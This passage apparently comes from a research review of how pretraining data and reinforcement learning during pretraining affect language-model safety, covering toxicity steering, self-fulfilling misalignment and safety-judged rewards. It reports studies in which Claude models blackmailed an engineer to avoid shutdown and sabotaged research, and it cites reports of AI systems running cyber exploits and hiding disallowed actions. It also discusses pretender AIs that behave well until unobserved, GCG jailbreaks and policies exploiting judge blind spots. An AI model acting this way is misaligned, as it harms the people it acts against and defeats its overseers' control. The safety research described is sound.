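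Adding text changes the target of training, much as reweighting does. If a developer adds documents from a distribution $s$, in an amount equal to a fraction $\lambda$ of the original corpus, the model learns to fit

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)+\lambda\,s(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1% barely changes the corpus as a whole, but it can greatly change the mix of examples within a rare kind of document. Suppose stories in which an AI must choose between obeying its developers and protecting itself make up 0.1% of a corpus, and the AI misbehaves in 45% of them. Adding 1% of stories in which the AI always behaves well lowers that share to 4%, while adding 1% in which it always misbehaves raises it to 95%. An ideal model would match the resulting rate in either case, so under maximum likelihood, good and abusive examples influence the model through the same mechanism.

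### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Post-training tends to suppress toxic output without removing what produces it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that if a model will keep some concept of toxicity anyway, developers may do better to let it learn a clear one, which they can find and suppress in later training.

Their reasoning depends on how networks store concepts. A network represents a feature of text, such as being rude or being in French, roughly as a direction in the space of its activations. It has more features to represent than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A feature's entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other feature:

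$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a unit vector. If two features have an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations ten units along one also moves them eight units along the other, so suppressing the first feature disturbs the second.

Li, Chen and colleagues first studied this in tiny networks that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. Geometry alone forces the largest overlap to be at least 0.43, and the typical entanglement was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but the difference mostly disappeared as the researchers added examples of them.

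They then trained OLMo 1B models from scratch on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough 4chan text to make up between 0 and 25% of the data. To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each attention head to recognise toxic statements in ToxiGen, a dataset largely about minority groups. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained only on C4. But more heads in the 25% model had very accurate probes, which matters for steering, a method that modifies only the heads with the most accurate probes.

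Steering shifts the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, and includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column gives the log loss on ordinary web text, in nats per token.

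| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
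| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model when neither was treated, as expected from maximum likelihood. But it was less toxic when both received the same treatment, whichever of these treatments was used.

The steering results fit the entanglement explanation less well than they first appear to. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 4chan model, suppressing it should do less damage elsewhere. But medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 nats and the C4 model's by only 0.12, and strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the C4 model under strong steering, since their losses were about the same. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on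 ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The probes were also trained on ToxiGen, so if the steering directions came from those probes, the ToxiGen results may overstate how well the method works.

DPO gives stronger evidence because it lowered toxicity far more in the 4chan model than in the C4 model on both tests, and the loss was only 0.02 nats higher. Supervised fine-tuning hardly benefited from the 4chan data, with ToxiGen toxicity of 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the C4 model.

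Li, Chen and colleagues also compared their approach with two labelling methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues. INST, the better of the two on ToxiGen, scored 19.0 on that benchmark and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The 4chan model with weak steering did better on all three measures. But if the labelled corpus was plain C4, it contained little toxic text to label, and the obvious next experiment is to label the 4chan posts.

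Adding more toxic text helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the C4 model's level. With DPO, the best share was between 10 and 15%. The 5% result is more relevant to developers because it is closer to the share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in large web collections. At 5%, toxicity after DPO was already down from 29.7 to 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts. A developer who plans to post-train a model may therefore gain little by first removing ordinary toxic web pages, and doing so may even be counterproductive. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxicity, which is consistent with this.

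This evidence is too limited to extend to other harms. The models had a billion parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens, and all the added toxic text came from 4chan, an extreme source with a distinctive style. The model may therefore have learned a feature closer to "sounds like 4chan" than to "is toxic". Prejudice in well-written essays might not cluster as neatly in the model's representations. For hazardous knowledge, a clearer representation is a drawback, because a model that represents weapons chemistry more clearly also understands it better.

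The protection also depends on the steering staying on. Anyone who has the weights can turn it off, which leaves a more toxic model than training on C4 alone would have produced, or steer in the opposite direction. A sharper distinction between good and bad text may also help an attacker, because it shortens the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues.

Li, Chen and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for adversarial strings, to attack the models on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the C4 model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time. The difference between the two steered models is only about one and a half standard errors. The 4chan model was also a much worse language model after strong steering, with a loss of 3.23, so some of its failures to comply may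 have been due to incompetence.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Web text contains a lot about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that learns from this text that AIs tend to scheme, and is then told that it is an AI, might scheme too. Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from the researcher Alex Turner. They tested it by varying only the text about AI in a model's training data.

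They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion more. For the unfiltered model, they reused the one that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for *Deep Ignorance*. For the filtered model, they removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000. They replaced this text, about 9% of the pretraining data, by repeating other documents. They trained the last two models on unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions acted badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, lectures and fiction.

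To measure the effect, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated matching documents, about 2,800 per question for each of the two actions. They held out the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

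| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions for which the model had read no matching documents. However, these held-out questions are fairly similar to the others, since a single model wrote both sets in the same format and about the same concerns, such as deception and power-seeking.

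The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%. A score of 51% is therefore about what a model with no preference would get. On the held-out questions, the added examples made no difference. The filtered model is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, since removing ordinary writing about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other.

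Simple frequency matching does not predict this asymmetry. In the invented corpus of AI stories, adding 1% of bad examples moved the rate of misbehaviour about as close to 100% as adding 1% of good examples moved it to zero. The test format may explain part of the asymmetry. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format, which also taught them to pick the correct answer. If the aligned action usually looks like the correct answer, this training would reinforce the good examples and counteract the bad ones.

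All four models were pretrained with the same objective, but their scores on the first set of questions ranged from 9% to 51%. This is roughly what we would expect from Shah's argument about the relative importance of data and objective, although no one appears to have given this test to models pretrained with a different objective.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples 9%. The model that had read misaligned examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, and the researchers suggest the same explanation, that post-training can more easily target behaviour the model already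 represents well. But when they added the misaligned examples only at a late stage, the harm could survive post-training.

Post-training slightly worsened the model trained on aligned examples. The post-training safety data was mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, and had little to do with an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

The aligned examples worked nearly as well when they were added late in training. One version added them only during midtraining, and another only during a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both needed about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding examples throughout. Among base models, later insertion had a larger effect. After post-training, the model with examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only at the very end. With one training run per condition, this two-point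 gap is too small to give much support to Korbak and colleagues' Fresh Start Hypothesis. The late results do mean a developer can try the method on an existing base model before paying to train a new one.

The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but the losses were uneven. With examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%. Models that saw the examples late did nearly as well as before on the science questions but lost six points on MMLU. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the average by only one point. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the researchers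 could not afford to measure.

The study's main weakness is that it tests models by having them choose between two described actions. This shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and an approved answer is usually easy to recognise. A model that uses tools on a long task gets no list of options, and models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to be tested on them. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily to train their strongest models. The aligned examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

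### Situations the examples never cover

In a forum discussion of these results, one reader argued that no choice of pretraining data could separate an aligned AI from one that pretends to be aligned until it is sure nobody is testing it. By Bayes' rule, the data changes the odds between the two only by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{pretender})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{aligned})}$$

If both would behave identically in every situation the data describes, this factor is 1, and no amount of text makes any difference.

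Another reader proposed writing about AIs that have been in use for many years, have had many chances to betray people, and never have. Suppose a pretender would betray people in a fraction $h$ of such situations. Then $n$ stories without a betrayal multiply its odds by $(1-h)^n$. With $h$ at 1%, the odds halve every 69 stories, and a thousand stories cut them by a factor of more than 20,000. This works against an impatient pretender, but if a pretender waits for a signal found in no story, $h$ is zero and the stories don't change its odds. The first reader's example of such a signal was a convincing argument against the training method. If developers had such an argument, they would not use the method, so they will never train a model on it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on the same kind of imitator.

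The first reader conceded that the conclusion holds only to the extent that training resembles Bayesian inference. Others replied that what matters in practice is which characters a base model has learned from its text and which of them post-training is likely to select. More text about trustworthy AIs should raise the share of trustworthy characters, even if it can't rule out a perfect impostor. That seems right, but it leaves open how far the good behaviour extends beyond the examples, which experiments can partly answer.

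*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this on fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on regenerated answers, in which the assistant more often reasoned about its values, reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

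They reached the same level with 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This was 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on near copies of the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

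A second set of experiments is closer to pretraining because it trained base models on ordinary-looking documents instead of chat transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, few of which resembled the test. After training on these documents and some generic chat data, a model had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on them. The advantage persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. A control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated stories would show how much of the gain came from the content, and the researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

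Their explanation is close to self-fulfilling misalignment. They think that in situations its safety training didn't cover, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI characters. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in one of the dilemmas supports this, since it sabotaged research more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If they are right, good documents would help by improving what the model falls back on.

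Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Before any alignment fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

However, in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues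 tested for blackmail, sabotage and false accusations in invented scenarios and used an audit that covers a finite list of failures. They warn that other situations could still produce harmful behaviour. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, since reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever earns a reward, even if the AIs in the training documents behaved well.

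## Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Methods that keep maximum likelihood train a model to reproduce text from the original corpus or an edited one. Reinforcement learning departs further from that objective. The model writes its own continuations, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually do this after pretraining, but since 2025 several groups have moved it earlier. Its effect on safety depends mostly on what developers reward.

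### A reward defines a target distribution

Let $q_0$ be a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and let $r(x)$ be the reward for a text $x$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,KL(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

As in post-training, the optimum is the reference distribution tilted towards high rewards and normalised by a constant $Z$:

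$$g(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, shows that maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the reverse KL to this tilted distribution. Substituting $\log g=\log q_0+r/\beta-\log Z$ gives

$$KL(q\,\|\,g)=KL(q\,\|\,q_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]+\log Z=-\frac{J(q)}{\beta}+\log Z$$

Reverse KL becomes practical because the reference, unlike the corpus, is a network that can compute $q_0(x)$ for any text. The unknown $Z$ does not affect the gradient. Reward-weighted regression has a target of the same form but fits it by minimizing forward KL on corpus text instead of the model's samples.

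Suppose a continuation is either harmless, with a reward of 1, or harmful, with a reward of 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-1/\beta}$. The table shows the resulting chance of harm after a neutral prompt, where the reference model's chance is 3%, and after a hostile prompt, where it is 80%.

| $\beta$ | After the neutral prompt | After the hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 3% | 80% |
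| 1 | 1.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the reward lowers the log-odds of harm by ten nats. An attacker whose prompt supplies five nats of evidence per sentence, the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimated range, needs about two more sentences to offset this. The hostile column also assumes that training included hostile prompts. If it did not, the model's response to them depends on how it generalises.

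Without the KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and argues that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. The paper also distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one.

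At the start of pretraining, there is no useful reference model, and the network's samples are gibberish whatever the reward. Methods for this stage therefore need real text to learn from until the model can write. Even once a useful reference model exists, many developers now omit the penalty for moving away from it. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, don't include one. Training on a model's own samples still tends to find solutions close to the original model, but without the penalty there is no mathematical guarantee that it will.

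### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Some methods use reinforcement learning to make the model better at prediction. One is Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The model reads part of a document, reasons at length about what might come next, and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

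"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on solutions to 4,428 competition mathematics problems, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the easiest of three sets of held-out tokens, the trained model predicted the next token correctly 45.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model predicting without reasoning first. On the hardest set, the figures were 23.8% and 20.4%. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

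Exact matching rejects a sentence that has the right meaning but different wording. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPT, a method in which the model predicts a whole sentence and a reward model checks whether it means the same as the start of the real text. In some tasks, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. The researchers first fine-tuned each base model to follow instructions. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, RLPT then raised accuracy from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on a mathematics competition.

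Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the reasoning directly. The model writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$, and the reward is how much the thought helped to predict it:

$$r(c)=\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar q$ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts the token without first generating a thought. If a thought raises the token's probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Averaged over the data, the reward equals the reduction in log loss. On a Qwen base model with 1.7 billion parameters, RLP raised the average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text reached 30.9%. After identical post-training, the scores were 42.5% with RLP and 39.9% with ordinary training.

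None of these rewards discourages harm. Under RLP, a thought that doubles the probability of a slur receives the same reward as one that doubles the probability of a chemical formula. Exact matching can even make a model more harmful in a hostile context. In the earlier example, people continue a hateful opening with hate 80% of the time and with an objection 20% of the time. If a single token decides between them, a model that matches these rates is rewarded on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of its attempts, but one that always predicts the hateful token is rewarded on 80%. For single tokens, the expected reward from exact matching is the quantity MixCE uses to approximate reverse cross-entropy, so it also favours the most common continuation. RLP's logarithmic reward still favours matching the corpus, as maximum likelihood does.

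*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, used a similar reward during midtraining. A larger model inserted thoughts into ordinary text, and Llama 3 8B learned first to imitate them and then to write thoughts that led to the real continuation. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics, it averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% without the midtraining. The paper also contains the most developed attempt to reward safety during pretraining.

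### Rewards for safe continuations

Meta released the first version in January 2026 and has since revised and retitled it. The safety method, self-improving pretraining, works on ordinary web documents:

1. Split a document into a prefix and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
2. Collect possible continuations of the prefix. These can include the original suffix, a version that another model has rewritten to be safe, and up to 16 rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the model in training.
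3. Have a judge, which is a post-trained language model, score the candidates for safety and quality.
4. Update the model to favour the better candidates, then move on to more text.

Tan and colleagues compared two kinds of update. Reward-filtered likelihood applies the ordinary log loss to the candidate with the highest score. Online DPO uses a good candidate $y^+$ and a bad one $y^-$, with the loss

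$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+)}{q_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y^-)}{q_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and all probabilities are conditional on the prefix. The formula comes from rearranging the tilted target, in which $\beta\log(g/q_0)$ equals the reward up to a constant. Only the gap between the two candidates matters, so both can become less probable as long as the bad one falls further. Adding the log loss on the good candidate is a common way to prevent this.

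The judge for the safety experiments was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the researchers fine-tuned until it was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. They also used a reward to train the rewriter. The reward was 1 if the rewriter copied a safe suffix exactly. For an unsafe suffix, the reward was the average of the judge's safety and quality scores.

The most important design choice is to leave the prefix unchanged, however unsafe it is. A filter would discard the whole document, so the model would have no example of what to write after such text. Here the model learns to follow unsafe text with a better continuation. Wang and colleagues' masking also kept toxic text in the context, but it supplied no replacement. In the two-outcome example, training covers the hostile prompts as well as the neutral ones.

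The main experiments trained a Llama base model with 1.4 billion parameters for another 2,000 steps, using online DPO with the original suffix and 16 rollouts. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a separate judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, rated safe. RedPajama is the web corpus used for training, and the test documents from it have unsafe prefixes. XSTest contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

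| Test | Starting model | More maximum likelihood | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 88.1 | 87.1 | 96.0 |
| RedPajama | 68.0 | 67.4 | 93.4 |
| ToxiGen | 80.1 | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 85.2 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| XSTest, dangerous requests | 39.5 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| Weighted average | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The average rose by 18.5% relative to the starting model, and the unsafe share fell from 23.1% to 8.9%. The largest gain was on text like that used in training. Half the outputs on dangerous requests were still unsafe. Tan and colleagues generated only the most likely continuation for each prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that this kind of test can miss a large risk under repeated sampling. Average capability on standard benchmarks rose slightly, from 47.6% to 49.1%.

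In a separate run that rewarded factual accuracy, the average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the rewards and most of the test scores, so part of this gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. On the two versions of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, scores rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points. Rewarding factuality did not improve safety, nor did rewarding safety improve factuality, so a developer who wants both has to include both in the reward.

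### How much comes from the rewritten text?

Some of the comparisons used no judge during training, which helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. Quality in the table is how often GPT-OSS-120B preferred a model's continuation to the starting model's, as a percentage, so 50 means no difference.

| Continued training | Safety | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
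|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, original text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, rewritten text | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, one unjudged rollout | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Filtered likelihood, rewrite or one rollout | 85.0 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Online DPO, original and one rollout | 82.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 |
| Online DPO, original and 16 rollouts | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Online DPO, 16 rollouts only | 88.9 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

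Maximum likelihood on rewritten text scored 11.0 points higher than maximum likelihood on the original text, while the best method scored 15.6 points higher. Reinforcement learning with a single rollout was less safe than this simple alternative, and needed 16 rollouts to be safer. Training with the judge also made the writing much better, which rewriting the text did not.

The model with the highest safety score, 99.5, wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. It had trained on its own unjudged samples. The expected gradient of the log loss on a model's own samples is zero, so this training doesn't correct random errors as they accumulate. Safety scores in general can be high even when the output is useless, so the judge also has to reward quality.

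Experiments that trained models from scratch, for 21,000 steps with one rollout per prefix, gave similar results. Maximum likelihood on the original text scored 85.2 for safety, and filtered likelihood that chose between a rollout and a rewrite scored 97.5. But maximum likelihood on rewritten text scored 96.7, so rewriting accounts for 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained. The judged rollouts mainly improved quality on ordinary prefixes, where the model beat the fully trained Llama in 32.4% of comparisons, compared with 1.6% for rewriting alone. The safety scores are hard to interpret because the models trained from scratch were so weak. The one trained by maximum likelihood on the original text scored higher on safety than the fully trained Llama but lost nearly every quality comparison.

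Early in training, the judge mostly chose original or rewritten suffixes because the rollouts were poor. It chose rollouts more often as the model improved. The model therefore first learns the language from real text, then improves using its own samples, somewhat like the hot start in loss truncation.

In the continued-training experiments, the method closely resembles post-training, except that it uses web documents instead of conversations. The starting model had already learned to predict the harmful text, and tilting leaves that ability in place. Training from scratch on rewritten suffixes could go further, because the model never has to learn the harmful wording. These experiments tested base models. To find out whether either version is more durable than ordinary post-training, researchers would need to give the models identical post-training and then attack them with fine-tuning.

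### Rollouts, judgements and an aligned model to begin with

With 16 rollouts, the model generates 16 tokens for every token of suffix. If the batch size of 256 counts prefixes, the 2,000-step run generated about a billion tokens to train on 66 million tokens of suffix. Judging can take even more computation. Tan and colleagues scored quality by comparing every pair of rollouts, which makes 120 pairs per suffix. Reading each pair once means processing over 30,000 tokens, not counting the prefix. Comparing all candidates with the same one would need far fewer judgements, but in the safety experiment it lowered quality on ordinary prefixes from 73.6 to 59.6.

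The methods that reward prediction also require a lot of compute. Dong and colleagues generated eight long responses for each of about 256,000 predicted tokens, or at least two million responses in total. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded only one token per document, yet ordinary training could process 35 times as much text with the same compute. Their method, RLP, still gave better results in that comparison, so the extra computation can be worthwhile for reasoning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, and suggest that it will make more sense when developers have more compute than good text. A version that uses only originals and rewrites, without rollouts, might not be much slower.

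The method also needs an aligned model to act as the judge, so it can't produce the first one. This is similar to Shah's proposal to train a new model on an aligned model's text. The method suits a developer who already has a trustworthy assistant and wants a safer base model for the next one, though the new model may inherit the judge's blind spots.

Distillation is a cheaper way to use an aligned model. In the experiments of Shang and colleagues, a safe teacher model replaces the tilted target $g$, so training needs no judge. They propose distillation because they consider it prohibitively expensive to build safety into each new model by pretraining.

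### Harm that the judge misses

A reward, like a label, can reduce only the harm that the judge detects. If 3% of the reference model's output is harmful and the judge scores a tenth of that harmful text the same as harmless text, the target still contains about 0.3% harmful text, however small $\beta$ is.

The result is worse if the missed texts score slightly higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmless text scores 0.95 and missed harmful text scores 0.99. At $\beta=0.01$, tilting multiplies the odds of missed harmful text by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the harmful share of the target rises to 14%. At $\beta=0.001$, nearly all of the target is harmful. Conditional training doesn't amplify missed harm in this way, because a label has the same effect however confidently the classifier applies it.

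*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) looked for such exploitation in post-training. Its main judge gives the probability that an answer is harmful, and the reward for an answer to a harmful prompt is one minus that probability. On a set of human-labelled answers, the judge rated 30 of the 267 harmful ones as harmless with high confidence, and it never rated a harmless one as harmful with high confidence. A model could therefore earn more reward during training by shifting its harmful answers towards the kinds that the judge rates as harmless.

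In practice, the harm that the first judge missed shrank in all 11 runs with this reward, as measured by a second judge. It usually shrank more slowly than the harm the first judge caught, so it made up a growing share of what remained. When the researchers replaced the probability with a pass-or-fail score, missed harm rose in both runs, probably because many of the missed answers had scored slightly below harmless ones and pass-or-fail scoring removed that difference.

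Adding other judges may not help much. Two widely used safety classifiers each missed about half of the same 30 answers, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. In a sample of late-training answers, humans labelled ten as harmful that the main judge had confidently passed. The other language models tested, including frontier models, caught at most one of those ten. Even so, training with rewards from an imperfect judge and an added reward for helpfulness reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

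### Targets that leave little diversity

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's range of answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how success over many attempts often falls even when accuracy on a single attempt rises. This narrowing matters more in pretraining than at the end of development, because later training depends on the base model's coverage.

Mode-seeking reverse KL is the usual suspect. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, argue that the target itself is often the problem. Their argument rests on the ratio between any two answers in the tilted target:

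$$\log\frac{g(y_1)}{g(y_2)}=\log\frac{q_0(y_1)}{q_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the optimal model is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely to give the better answer. A model that reaches this optimum has almost no diversity left. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero and concludes that it prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will almost certainly never be sampled.

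Answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio whatever the value of $\beta$, so a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common correct one. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL in the penalty doesn't change this.

The equal-reward case is fairly reassuring for safety, because a reward that only distinguishes harmful from harmless text preserves the variety of harmless text, at least in the target. The risk to that variety comes from adding a finely graded quality score, which Tan and colleagues needed to avoid gibberish. Their tests used only the most likely continuation, so they could not detect a loss of variety.

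Training can also collapse a model's outputs further than the target distribution does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the model had favoured from the start, but the target distribution can't explain why some settled on the less likely "2".

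Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards of good answers so that the target treats them equally. It takes the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{q_0(z)}{q_0(y)}$$

Substituting this into the target makes $g(y)$ proportional to $q_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which is the same for every good answer. In the experiment with two numbers, many runs then gave both answers about equally often. On creative chat prompts, a smaller Qwen model trained this way scored 1.45 to 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 when trained with two standard algorithms. It also gave more distinct kinds of answer, though its answers were closer in meaning to one another than the original model's.

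*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes each outcome's target probability proportional to its reward instead of exponential in it. If there were only two outcomes, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, their probabilities would be 53% and 47%. This is a drawback for safety, because a harmful outcome with a tenth of the reward of a harmless one would still be a tenth as likely.

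A different weakness of mode anchoring is that it can amplify the judge's mistakes. Under the ordinary target, a harmful answer that the judge wrongly passes stays rare if the reference model seldom writes it. The anchored target makes that answer as likely as the most common good one, even if the reference model gave it a probability of one in a million. Capping the bonus at $\beta\log 100$ would limit the boost to a factor of 100, but the rarest good answers would then stay rare.
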